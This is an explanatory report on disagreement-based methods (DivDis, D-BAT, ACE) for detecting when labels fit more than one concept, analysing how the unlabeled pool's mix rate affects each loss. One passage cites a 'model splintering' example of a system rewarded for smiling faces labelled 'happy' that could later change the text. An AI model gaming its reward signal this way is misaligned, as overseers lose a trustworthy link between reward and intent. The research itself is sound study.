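# How the make-up of unlabeled data affects concept detection by disagreement

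## Why these methods need unlabeled examples

Concept detection by disagreement is a family of machine-learning methods for checking whether a set of labeled examples fits more than one rule. People train a classifier on labeled examples, then use it to label new ones. If two rules both reproduce all the training labels, those labels cannot determine which rule the classifier should apply to new examples. Ordinary training usually learns one of the rules and gives no sign that the other also fits. Disagreement methods train several classifiers on the same labels and reward them for giving different answers on a second, unlabeled set of examples. A person can then examine the examples where the classifiers disagree and decide which answer is right.

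Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. A later method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In all three, the labeled training examples are the source data, and the unlabeled examples are the pool. The pool usually comes from the setting where people intend to use the classifier.

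### Cows, camels and a missing photograph

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of telling cows from camels. In the source data, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can get every label right by using either the animal or the background. Each of these labeling rules is a concept. The people who collected the photographs presumably wanted to classify by animal, so that is the intended concept, and classifying by background is an unintended one. Because the two concepts give the same label on every source example, the source data has a complete spurious correlation. A photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, since one concept labels it "cow" and the other "camel", but the source data contains no such photograph.

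Collecting more cows on grass would not help. Lee and colleagues make this precise by considering all the classifiers that do well on the source distribution, meaning the process that generates the source data. For a small tolerance ε, this set is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where F contains every classifier the network could represent and L(f) is the expected loss of f on the source distribution. Both the animal classifier and the background classifier belong to F^ε. Any two members give nearly identical predictions on source images, including held-out images that neither saw in training. So the usual way of choosing between models, which is to compare their accuracy on held-out data, gives no reason to pick one over the other.

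Lee and colleagues treat two members of F^ε as equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every example x in the pool. A computer can check this by comparing two finite lists of predictions, whereas it could not compare the functions over all possible images. The result therefore depends on the pool. If the pool holds only cows on grass and camels on sand, "by animal" and "by background" count as the same classifier, and training for disagreement cannot separate them without making one of them misclassify some images. Adding one cow on sand makes them different in principle, though training may still not find the difference.

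Real datasets often have a weaker version of the problem. Lee and colleagues cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a chest drain to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to rely on the drain and then do badly on untreated patients. The correlation is incomplete because some labeled patients have the disease but no drain. Many existing methods for spurious correlations work by giving such exceptions more weight. When the correlation is complete, there are no labeled exceptions to reweight, so any further evidence has to come from outside the source data.

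### Why ordinary training finds only one concept

Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a classifier only to reduce its average error on the labeled examples. When two concepts fit these examples equally well, ERM still returns a single classifier, which tends to follow the simpler concept.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong this tendency can be. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit was a zero and the photograph showed a car; in the other the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these pairs, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs. The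 photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy with photographs alone. Networks can also prefer a simple feature when it is less accurate than the alternatives. On synthetic data, Shah and colleagues found that networks relied only on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though more complex features in the same data were right every time.

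*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for one small case. It studies a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two of its inputs match, while a third input alone nearly always predicts the label. This shortcut is simpler because it needs one input instead of a combination of two. If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the exceptions goes to zero and accuracy on everything else goes to one, even after the network trains on roughly as much data as it would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule but retains the shortcut too.

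More source data can therefore help when there are exceptions in it. An accounting scheme from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes clear why it cannot help when there are none. They model a trained network as the classifier p that minimizes

K(p) + N · D(p),

where K(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose "by animal" takes more bits to describe than "by background" but predicts better. It then wins once N exceeds

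(K_animal − K_background) / (D_background − D_animal).

Under a complete spurious correlation, the two concepts predict the source labels equally well, so the denominator is zero and no finite dataset size N is large enough for the more complex concept to be preferred over the simpler one. This is an idealization of what networks do, though Marty and colleagues found that real networks followed the predicted order of solutions on a modified digit dataset.

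Which concept counts as "simpler" depends on the learning algorithm. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ERM as converging to whichever concept best matches the algorithm's built-in tendencies, which vary with the network's architecture and earlier training. They also depend on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the network's weights. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with the optimizer Muon learn several features more evenly than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, which helps when the spurious feature is dominant and can hurt when it is weak. A network may also hold information that its predictions do not use. In a spectral analysis of the digit-and-photograph task, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports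 that trained networks do learn features of the photographs. This is mildly encouraging for disagreement methods, since a second classifier might be able to build on those features once it is rewarded for doing so.

Networks trained independently, as in a standard ensemble, do not reliably learn to use different features. In Shah and colleagues' tests, ensembles of such networks still relied only on the simplest feature. On a three-dimensional toy problem, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all used a roughly equal blend of the available features. In both cases the models resembled one another, so comparing them gives little indication of what else the labels could mean.

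Searching the pool for examples on which a single classifier is unsure doesn't work either. A classifier that relies on the background confidently misclassifies a cow in the desert, so this search would miss it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-feature toy example, in which a classifier that has learned the spurious feature is uncertain about points it already classifies correctly, so it learns little when those points are labeled.

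### The two stages

Disagreement methods have two stages. In the first, several classifiers train on the source labels, and an extra term in the training objective, the disagreement loss, rewards them for differing on the unlabeled pool. This report calls each classifier a head, even when it is a separate network. The term comes from DivDis, where the classifiers are separate output layers on one shared network and train simultaneously. D-BAT uses entirely separate networks and trains them in order, the first by plain ERM and the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first. Pagliardini and colleagues trained them in order because training both at once proved unstable.

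In the cow and camel task, the source labels are meant to keep both heads accurate on ordinary photographs, while the unlabeled pool is meant to make them disagree on cows in the desert. One head then has to use something other than the background, and the animal is the other feature that fits the labels.

The second stage chooses among the heads, using information that the first stage did not have. Usually someone labels a few pool examples, preferably ones on which the heads differ, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. A person can also inspect the heads directly. On the digit-and-photograph task, Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, and found that one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph was supposed to determine the label could have picked the right head from that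 visualization alone. Pagliardini and colleagues also allow averaging the heads instead of choosing one, which produces an uncertain answer wherever the heads conflict.

The second stage can only choose from what the first stage found. Benoit and colleagues call the first stage the critical one for this reason, and a comparison in the DivDis paper supports this. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds photographed against land or water, altered so that bird and background always match in the source data. A plain ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Using labels to pick the better network raised that only to 36.0%, while two heads trained to disagree reached 82.4% after the same kind of selection.

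### What counts as detecting an ambiguity

A method detects a concept ambiguity when its heads all fit the source labels but disagree on pool examples in a way that follows two distinct concepts. It can fail because the heads agree on the pool examples, or because their disagreement doesn't follow two distinct concepts.

A miss occurs when the source labels fit two concepts but the heads do not separate them. Both heads might classify by background, or each might use some blend of animal and background. They then agree on most images of cows in the desert, so the user sees nothing to investigate.

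A false alarm occurs when the heads disagree on an input that both concepts label the same way. For example, a strong disagreement loss might make one head label some photographs of cows on grass as camels. Both concepts give those photographs the label "cow", so the disagreement results from the training objective and gives the user no information about the labels. Daniels and colleagues call such disagreement artificial. The DivDis paper states that the heads will not diversify if only one function can achieve low training loss, which would rule out false alarms on unambiguous data. I would not rely on that condition for large networks, because they can generally fit the source labels with many functions that differ on other data.

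Even a well-behaved ensemble can disagree about inputs that have no right answer. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained groups of three networks to sort the digits one to nine into three classes. In most or all of the training images, a color also indicated the class. They tested the networks on zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When the color cue was strong, the networks gave confident and conflicting answers on most of the zeros. That conflict may well come from a real shortcut in the source data, but labeling the zeros can't resolve it. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that networks can all settle on the same shortcut and show no conflict, in which case disagreement fails to reveal the shortcut.

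Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE paper, calls the more general form of this problem in AI safety "model splintering". In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 18), he describes it as the breakdown of the features or concepts that a system's goals are built on. The interview's example is a system that earns reward for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. The system later becomes able to change the text, so the face and the word no longer go together.

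The heads can learn to disagree only about features that vary separately in the unlabeled pool, as Armstrong's other example in the AXRP interview shows. Each source image has one digit above another, with two zeros labeled "zero" and two ones labeled "one". People see two concepts that fit these labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so the source data fits hundreds of concepts. Many unlabeled images of a zero above a one let the heads separate top from bottom, whereas images of digits with mismatched left and right halves would let them separate different features.

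### What a pool contains

With one intended and one unintended concept, pool examples fall into three kinds. An agreeing example gets the same label from both concepts, and a conflicting example gets different labels. Conflicting examples form two groups, one for each direction: cows on sand and camels on grass. A foreign example is one to which the task's labels do not properly apply, such as a photograph of a truck or a corrupted file. Here is an invented pool of 1,000 photographs with no foreign examples:

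| Photograph | By animal | By background | Kind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | agreeing | 480 |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | agreeing | 420 |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | conflicting | 70 |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | conflicting | 30 |

The mix rate is the share of conflicting examples in the pool, here (70 + 30) / 1,000, or 0.1. Daniels and colleagues also define a separate rate for each group, here 0.07 and 0.03, which need not be equal.

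Benoit and colleagues use the spurious ratio, the share of a dataset on which the unintended concept gives the same label as the intended one. This pool has a spurious ratio of 900 / 1,000, or 0.9. With two binary concepts, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio. A spurious ratio of 1 means a complete spurious correlation and a mix rate of 0. At 0.5, the background carries no information about the animal. At 0, the two concepts always conflict.

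The conversion assumes that both concepts have a proper answer for every example, which isn't true of foreign examples. Adding 250 photographs of trucks to the pool above makes it 8% conflicting examples, 72% agreeing examples and 20% trucks. The conversion also fails when there is a third concept, because Daniels and colleagues count an example toward the mix rate if any two concepts disagree on it, whereas a spurious ratio compares the intended concept with one unintended concept at a time.

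The mix rate of the pool differs from the "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper, which Lee and colleagues vary in their digit-and-photograph experiment and which describes the source data. The source data has a complete spurious correlation at a mix ratio of 0, and at 1 it has the same distribution as the pool, where digit and photograph are unrelated. A mix ratio of 1 therefore corresponds to a conflicting share of only about half. Raising the mix ratio adds labeled exceptions to the source data, which makes the task easier for ERM as well, whereas raising the mix rate of the pool adds no labels.

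## What mix of examples each loss assumes

Suppose training has worked perfectly, so that one head labels every photograph by animal and the other by background. Both heads fit all the source labels, and in the pool they disagree on exactly the conflicting examples. In the invented pool of cows and camels, these are 100 of the 1,000 photographs.

No other pair of heads should get a lower disagreement loss than the correct pair, in which each head has learned one of the two concepts. If one does, minimizing the loss pushes training away from the concepts. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE meet this requirement on different pools because their losses are lowest at different amounts of disagreement. For confident heads and two balanced classes, the DivDis loss is lowest when the heads disagree on half the pool, and the D-BAT loss is lowest when they disagree on all of it. The ACE loss is lowest whenever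 the heads disagree confidently on at least a chosen number of examples.

### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on the pool, so that knowing one head's answer to a photograph would not help anyone guess the other's. Its disagreement loss is the mutual information between the two sets of answers:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) · P₂(b)) ].

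Here a and b each stand for "cow" or "camel", and the sum runs over the four combinations. P(a, b) is the share of the pool on which head 1 answers a and head 2 answers b. P₁(a) is the share on which head 1 answers a, and P₂(b) is the share on which head 2 answers b. When the answers are independent, P(a, b) equals P₁(a) · P₂(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is MI. Any dependence makes MI positive. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

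A head could reach independence cheaply by calling every pool photograph a cow. Lee and colleagues discourage this with an optional class-balance term for each head i,

B_i = Σ P_i(a) · log [ P_i(a) / p(a) ],

where p(a) is the share of the pool that the user expects to belong to class a. The term is zero when the head assigns the classes in the expected proportions. Users who expect the pool to resemble the source data in this respect can take p from the source labels. For two heads, the full objective is then

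L₁ + L₂ + λ₁ · MI + λ₂ · (B₁ + B₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the heads' ordinary classification losses on the source labels, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user chooses.

Lee and colleagues prefer independence to plain disagreement because a head can disagree with another without using any new features. A head that outputs the opposite of another head on every pool example disagrees with it completely, yet relies on the same features. Penalizing mutual information discourages exact opposites as much as exact copies, since in both cases one head's answer determines the other's.

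The mutual information of the correct pair has a simple form when each concept labels half the pool "cow" and the two kinds of conflict are equally common. Before anyone looks at the background, the animal label carries one bit of uncertainty. Once the background is known, the only open question is whether the photograph is a conflicting one, which happens with probability r, the mix rate. So

MI = 1 − H(r), where H(r) = −r · log₂ r − (1 − r) · log₂(1 − r).

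H(r) is the binary entropy of the mix rate r. The formula 1 − H(r) gives 0.53 bits at a mix rate of 0.1, 0.19 bits at 0.25, zero at 0.5 and 1 bit at 1.0. The invented pool is close to balanced, and its correct pair scores 0.54 bits.

Two confident heads would have to disagree on about 500 photographs to reduce that 0.54 to zero while still splitting the pool about evenly. Only 100 photographs are conflicting, so at least 400 of the disagreements would be artificial, falling on cows on grass and camels on sand.

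The heads can also lower the loss by making uncertain predictions. Lee and colleagues' published code uses predicted probabilities instead of final answers. It multiplies the two heads' probabilities for each example and averages the products over a batch. If both heads give "cow" a probability of 50% on every pool photograph, each P(a, b) is 0.25 and the mutual information is zero, whatever the mix rate. With p set to one half, the balance term is also zero. Daniels and colleagues point out that nothing in the DivDis loss penalizes this uncertainty, and they connect this to DivDis's weaker recovery of both concepts on realistic datasets.

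Pagliardini and colleagues also object that a small batch gives a poor estimate of mutual information, because mutual information is a property of the whole pool. This problem looks minor with only two classes. By the standard large-sample approximation, two independent concepts would show an average of about 0.01 bits in a batch of 64 examples, compared with 0.53 bits at a mix rate of 0.1. The approximation gets worse as the number of classes grows, because there are more combinations to count.

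### D-BAT: opposite answers

After freezing its first head, D-BAT trains the second to minimize its classification loss on the source labels plus α times the average, over the pool, of

A(x) = −log [ p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow) ].

In this formula, x is a pool example, p₁(cow) is the probability that head 1 gives to "cow" for x, the other three terms are defined the same way, and α is a weight. The quantity in brackets is the chance that the two heads' answers would differ if each head drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. A(x) is therefore close to zero when the heads confidently disagree and large when they confidently agree.

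If each head in a correct pair gives its own answer a probability of 99%, the chance that they give different answers on a conflicting example is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and the loss is 0.02 nats. On an agreeing example, the chance of different answers is 2 · 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0198, and the loss is 3.92 nats. The average loss over the pool is about 3.5 nats at a mix rate of 0.1, 2.0 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.0.

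Every agreeing example raises the correct pair's loss, and greater confidence raises it further. At 99.9% confidence, the loss on an agreeing example is 6.2 nats. A second head that gave both classes 50% on every photograph would have a loss of only 0.69 nats per example, and the correct pair (at 99% confidence) has a lower average loss than that only if the mix rate is above about 0.83. A second head that contradicted the first on every photograph would have a loss near zero.

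This follows from the argument Pagliardini and colleagues use to derive the loss. They want to bound the first head's error on the pool, where they have no labels. If some classifier is right on both the source data and the pool, the first head's error on the pool is at most its largest disagreement there with any classifier that fits the source data. D-BAT searches for the classifier that disagrees most. This worst-case bound holds at any mix rate, but the classifier D-BAT finds may not match the intended concept. On a pool with many agreeing examples, the classifier that disagrees most with "by background" may also mislabel cows on grass.

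Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simplified case where the pool has a mix rate of 1. Their source data has two binary features, which they compare to color and shape, and both always match the label. The first head uses color alone. The pool is spread evenly over the combinations missing from the source data, so color and shape point to different labels in every pool example. The second head can therefore disagree with the first on every pool example only by following shape. They also suggest that D-BAT should work as long as the pool contains varied combinations of the features, which is a weaker condition than the one in the proof, where the pool has no examples in which color and shape agree.

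Users can compensate for agreeing examples by lowering α. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth. They found that smaller values worked better when the pool was close to the source distribution, because strong pressure to disagree could force the second head into errors. Larger networks also needed smaller values because they can more easily disagree in irrelevant ways. Daniels and colleagues expect the best α to depend on the mix rate and usually to be below one. A small α limits the harm the loss does on agreeing examples, but it weakens the useful pressure on conflicting examples by the same factor.

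When the heads are trained in order, the result also depends on the first head, because the second can separate the concepts only as well as the first does. If ERM strongly prefers the background, the first head is a good background classifier. If neither concept is much simpler than the other, Daniels and colleagues expect the first head to label some conflicting examples by animal and others by background. A second head that contradicts it everywhere then also blends the two concepts, even at a mix rate of 1. Pagliardini and colleagues still advise against training both heads at once, because in their toy problem that produced two moderately complex classifiers and missed the simplest one.

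The same paper calls mutual information the wrong measure of diversity because it scores two heads that always disagree the same as two heads that always agree. In its demonstration, the pool contains only conflicting examples, and minimizing mutual information does favor a wrong second classifier. In the corresponding example from Lee and colleagues, half the pool is agreeing and half is conflicting, so exactly opposed heads would be the wrong result. Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about what a pool contains.

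### ACE: a minimum number of conflicts

ACE applies its disagreement loss to only part of the pool. The user supplies a lower bound on the share of conflicting examples in each direction, and training then repeats these steps:

1. For each pool example, multiply the probability that head 1 gives to "cow" by the probability that head 2 gives to "camel".
2. Select the k₁ examples with the highest products, where k₁ is the number of pool examples times the assumed bound for this direction, rounded down.
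3. On those examples only, train head 1 toward "cow" and head 2 toward "camel".
4. Do the same in the other direction, selecting k₂ examples and training head 1 toward "camel" and head 2 toward "cow".

Written as a formula, with equal weight on the two directions, the loss is

(1/k₁) · Σ [ −log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel) ] + (1/k₂) · Σ [ −log p₁(camel) − log p₂(cow) ],

where the first sum runs over the k₁ selected examples and the second over the k₂. Examples outside both selections contribute nothing, so the heads are free to agree on them. The heads usually differ a little at the start because of their random initial weights, and the loss turns those small differences into confident ones. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero during training, so that early selections, when the heads are still poor, have less influence.

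The bounds have to hold in each direction separately, as the invented pool shows. Its 1,000 photographs include 70 cows on sand and 30 camels on grass. Suppose the user correctly assumes a total mix rate of at least 0.1 and splits it evenly, so that k₁ and k₂ are both 50. There are enough cows on sand to fill one selection, but the other contains all 30 camels on grass and 20 photographs on which the concepts agree. With a correct pair of heads that are 99% confident, each of those 20 has a loss of about 4.6 nats, and the total loss is 1.9 nats. If the user instead assumes 0.03 in each direction, the total loss drops to 0.04 nats, and it would be zero if the heads were certain.

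For pools with uneven groups, Daniels and colleagues offer a version that ranks disagreements in both directions together. With a total bound of 0.1, it would select the 100 strongest disagreements in the invented pool, in either direction. With the correct pair, these would be the 70 cows on sand and the 30 camels on grass, so the uneven split would cause no problem.

The share of suitable examples also varies from batch to batch. For image and text datasets, Daniels and colleagues drew 64 pool examples at a time, so a bound of 0.05 in one direction selects three examples per batch. If the true share in that direction is also 0.05, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three suitable examples. In those batches the loss pushes the heads to disagree on at least one example where it shouldn't, even though the bound holds for the pool as a whole. A bound somewhat below the true share leaves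 room for this variation.

### Which pools let the correct pair win

The table gives the value of each disagreement loss for the correct pair, assuming balanced classes and conflicts split evenly between the two directions. The DivDis column includes only mutual information and assumes fully confident heads, while the other columns assume 99% confidence. Values are comparable only within a column.

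| Mix rate | DivDis (bits) | D-BAT (nats) | ACE, total bound 0.1 (nats) | ACE, total bound 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Daniels and colleagues turn this pattern into three propositions, using the idea of a proper scoring rule from forecasting theory. A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty, and it is proper if no forecast gets a lower penalty than the true one. Here the forecast is a pair of heads, and the true forecast is the pair that reproduces the two concepts with certainty. No loss can go below zero, and some pair of heads can always reach zero, so in each proof they check whether the true pair does.

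For DivDis, the correct pair reaches zero only if the two concepts are independent on the pool. Let a be the share of the pool that the animal concept labels "cow", and b the share that the background concept labels "cow". Independent concepts would conflict on a share

r* = a · (1 − b) + (1 − a) · b

of the pool. The difference r* − r equals twice the covariance between the two labels. For labels with only two values, zero covariance is the same as independence, so DivDis is proper exactly when r = r*. With balanced classes, r* is 0.5.

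For D-BAT, the average of A(x) is zero only if the heads are certain to disagree on every pool example. The correct pair does that only when every example is conflicting, so D-BAT is proper exactly when the mix rate is 1.

ACE is proper exactly when the assumed bound in each direction does not exceed the true share. If the bounds hold, the correct pair of heads ranks the truly conflicting examples first, so the heads disagree in the right direction on every selected example and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, the selection has to include an example on which the correct pair does not disagree in that direction. The proof treats the pool as one fixed set of examples, so it does not account for the batch noise described above.

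A proper loss guarantees only that no other pair of heads scores better than the correct one, and many may score equally well. Daniels and colleagues note that ERM is proper because it gives every pair that fits the source labels the same score. ACE with a bound of zero selects nothing, so it is proper for the same reason. With a bound of 0.03 in each direction on the invented pool, any two heads that confidently disagree on 30 photographs each way get a perfect score, even if those photographs have nothing in common except blur. A higher bound rules out more of these wrong pairs but is also more likely to exceed the true rate.

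D-BAT has the narrowest condition of the three, but it constrains the second head the most when that condition holds. If the first head classifies by background and every pool example is conflicting, the second head reaches the lowest loss only by labeling every pool example by animal. DivDis constrains the second head less at its own matching rate, because many labelings of the pool are independent of the background.

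The propositions also concern the disagreement loss alone. Training minimizes that loss together with the classification loss on the source labels, and a pair of heads with a lower disagreement loss may have a high classification loss. For example, a head that labels a pool photograph of a cow on grass "camel" will probably make the same mistake on similar source photographs. Training can therefore still find the right concepts with a disagreement loss that fails the test, provided the alternatives that score better on it have a high enough classification loss. The DivDis proposition covers only the mutual information, not the class-balance term. With that term included, the correct pair reaches a loss of zero only if both concepts also divide the pool in the proportions p.

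Less has been proved about the combined objective. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies objectives that combine fitting the source data with disagreeing on other data. Ideally, such training would maximize α times the rate of disagreement on the pool, minus the error rate on the source data. Gradient-based training can't optimize those rates directly, so it uses smooth losses instead. A smooth loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it also maximizes the ideal quantity. Marchant and colleagues prove that two related losses from other researchers are not Bayes consistent. They note that the D-BAT objective "lacks a formal consistency guarantee", but do not prove that it is inconsistent. A guarantee would not remove the dependence on the mix rate, because every disagreement on the pool, including artificial ones,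 increases the ideal quantity.

### Unequal classes

The matching rate of 0.5 for DivDis holds whenever at least one of the two concepts splits the pool evenly. If both are uneven, r* can be far from 0.5, so a low mix rate is not always a mismatch for DivDis. For example, if 90% of the animals in a pool are cows and 90% of the backgrounds are grass, r* is 0.18. With independent concepts, a pool of 1,000 such photographs would have 810 cows on grass, 90 cows on sand, 90 camels on grass and 10 camels on sand. If 90% of the animals were cows but only 10% of the backgrounds were grass, r* would be 0.82.

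Daniels and colleagues calculated r* for the realistic datasets in their experiments. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair color is the intended concept and gender the unintended one. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The intended concept is whether the sentences contradict each other, and the unintended one is whether negation words such as "never" appear. In both datasets, one kind of conflict is much more common than the other. Dark-haired women make up 98% of the conflicting examples in CelebA, and blond men the other 2%. In MultiNLI, 94% are contradictions without a negation word. The experiments varied the mix rate while keeping these proportions fixed, which changed the class shares and so moved r* as well:

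| Mix rate of the pool | r* for CelebA | r* for MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

DivDis is proper only where r* equals the mix rate. The two are equal near a mix rate of 0.5 for MultiNLI and near 0.75 for CelebA. As the mix rate in CelebA rises, dark-haired women replace dark-haired men and blond women. Between mix rates of 0.5 and 1.0, the share of people with dark hair rises from 86% to 98%, and the share of men falls from 38% to 2%. In Waterbirds, 79% of the birds are land birds, but the backgrounds are half land and half water, so r* stays at 0.5.

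Unequal classes also change how much a mismatch matters. Calculated from the CelebA class shares, the mutual information of the correct pair is about 0.24 bits at a mix rate of 0.25, 0.06 at 0.5, almost zero at 0.75 and 0.14 at 1.0. With balanced classes, the value at 1.0 is 1 bit. The penalty is smaller on CelebA because a concept that puts 98% of the pool in one class carries only 0.14 bits of information. A mix rate that is too high should therefore push the heads away from the correct pair much less strongly on CelebA than on a balanced dataset.

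Class imbalance does not change the D-BAT condition, which is still a mix rate of 1, but it affects ACE when the user sets a separate bound for each direction. At a mix rate of 0.5, blond men are 1% of the CelebA pool, so even a cautious total bound of 0.1 fails if the user splits it into 0.05 for each direction. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Daniels and colleagues used the version that ranks both directions together.

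Lee and colleagues report that DivDis is "not very sensitive" to p, the class shares the user assumes in the balance term. They tried values between 0 and 1 on Waterbirds, and 0.1 still gave close to 80% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing the balance term made almost no difference on some of their datasets with a complete spurious correlation and lowered worst-group accuracy by four to six percentage points on others.

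This is reassuring about p, because the user will often be unable to choose a value that suits both heads. In Waterbirds, a p that matches the birds (79% land) gives a correct background head a penalty of about 0.2 nats, since that head labels only half the pool "land". However, the experiment provides little evidence about r*, because varying p changes the user's assumption but not the pool's class shares, and r* in Waterbirds is 0.5 throughout. CelebA, where r* ranges from 0.40 to 0.96, would have been a harder test.

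## A two-dimensional case, and what the source labels prevent

Benoit and colleagues worked through a small task that makes it easy to see how far the source labels can make up for a mismatched disagreement loss. Every example is a point in a square, and every classifier is a straight line through the center.

### The task

Each point has a horizontal coordinate x₁ and a vertical coordinate x₂, both between −1 and 1. The intended concept puts a point in class 1 if x₁ is positive, while the unintended concept does so if x₂ is negative.

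| Quarter of the square | x₁ | x₂ | Intended concept | Unintended concept | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | negative | positive | 0 | 0 | agreeing |
| Lower right | positive | negative | 1 | 1 | agreeing |
| Upper right | positive | positive | 1 | 0 | conflicting |
| Lower left | negative | negative | 0 | 1 | conflicting |

The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so the spurious correlation is complete.

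The angle of the boundary, measured counterclockwise from the horizontal axis, identifies each classifier. The unintended concept is the line at 0° and the intended concept is the line at 90°. At 180° the boundary is horizontal again, but the classes have swapped sides, so this classifier disagrees with the unintended concept everywhere. Any line between 0° and 90° passes only through the conflicting quarters, so it labels every source point correctly. In an earlier version of this task, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads with DivDis, and the heads spread across that whole range, including the 45° diagonal.

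### DivDis-Seq stops at half the pool

Benoit and colleagues assume ERM finds the unintended concept and use it as the fixed first head for both methods. D-BAT already trains its heads one after the other. For DivDis, they made a variant, DivDis-Seq, that keeps the DivDis loss but trains the second head after freezing the first. Any difference between the two results then comes from the loss rather than the training order.

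The spurious ratio r of the pool ranges from 0 to 0.5, which corresponds to mix rates from 1 down to 0.5. At r = 0, the pool fills only the two conflicting quarters. As r rises, the pool spreads from the vertical axis into the agreeing quarters, until it covers the whole square at r = 0.5.

The pool is symmetric about the center, so every line splits it evenly between the classes. The mutual information of two heads is then zero exactly when they disagree on half the pool. Conflicting points make up a share 1 − r of the pool, so the second head has to disagree with the first on a fraction 1 / (2(1 − r)) of them. A line at an angle β between 45° and 90° disagrees with the horizontal line on all the conflicting points except those between itself and the vertical axis, which are a fraction cot(β)/2. Setting 1 − cot(β)/2 equal to 1 / (2(1 − r)) gives the formula in the paper:

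β = π/2 − arctan( (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) ).

| Spurious ratio | Mix rate | Angle of the second head | Conflicting points it labels by the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 56° | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90° | 100% |

At mix rates above 0.5, DivDis-Seq fails because its heads disagree too little. The second head reaches zero mutual information with the first while still agreeing with it on many points where the two concepts conflict, so it stops at a blend of the concepts. Pagliardini and colleagues used the case r = 0 to argue against mutual information, and they too found that it selects the diagonal.

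Benoit and colleagues confirmed these results by training linear classifiers on 500 source points and 5,000 pool points. They have no proof for ordinary DivDis, which trains both heads at once. In their experiments, it found both concepts at r = 0.5 but missed the intended one at r = 0. It may have missed that concept because, when every pool point is conflicting, many pairs of lines, such as those at about 27° and 63°, disagree on exactly half the pool, and most of these pairs contain neither concept.

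### D-BAT and two infinite losses

At r = 0, every line from 90° to 180° disagrees with the first head on all the pool points. The D-BAT disagreement loss is therefore zero for all of these lines, and the source labels determine which one D-BAT learns. Only the line at 90° fits every source label, so D-BAT finds the intended concept.

At r = 0.5, Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 1 places the second head at 180°, where it mislabels every source point. Their proof assumes hard predictions, in which each head gives one class a probability of 1 and the other 0. If two such heads agree on a pool point, the loss there is −log 0, which is infinite. Only the line at 180° avoids agreement everywhere, so they conclude that D-BAT must select it, whatever the source loss and the weight α on disagreement. The same reasoning applies at every ratio between 0 and 0.5, so the second head would jump from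 90° to 180° as soon as the pool contained any agreeing region.

This step of the proof does not hold for the cross-entropy loss normally used in training. A hard classifier at 180° assigns zero probability to the correct label of every source point, so its source loss is also infinite. The line at 90° has zero source loss but infinite disagreement loss, and for the lines in between, both losses are infinite. Every line therefore has an infinite total loss, so the totals can't show which line is best. The conclusion would follow if the source loss were bounded, as an error rate is, and the disagreement loss were not.

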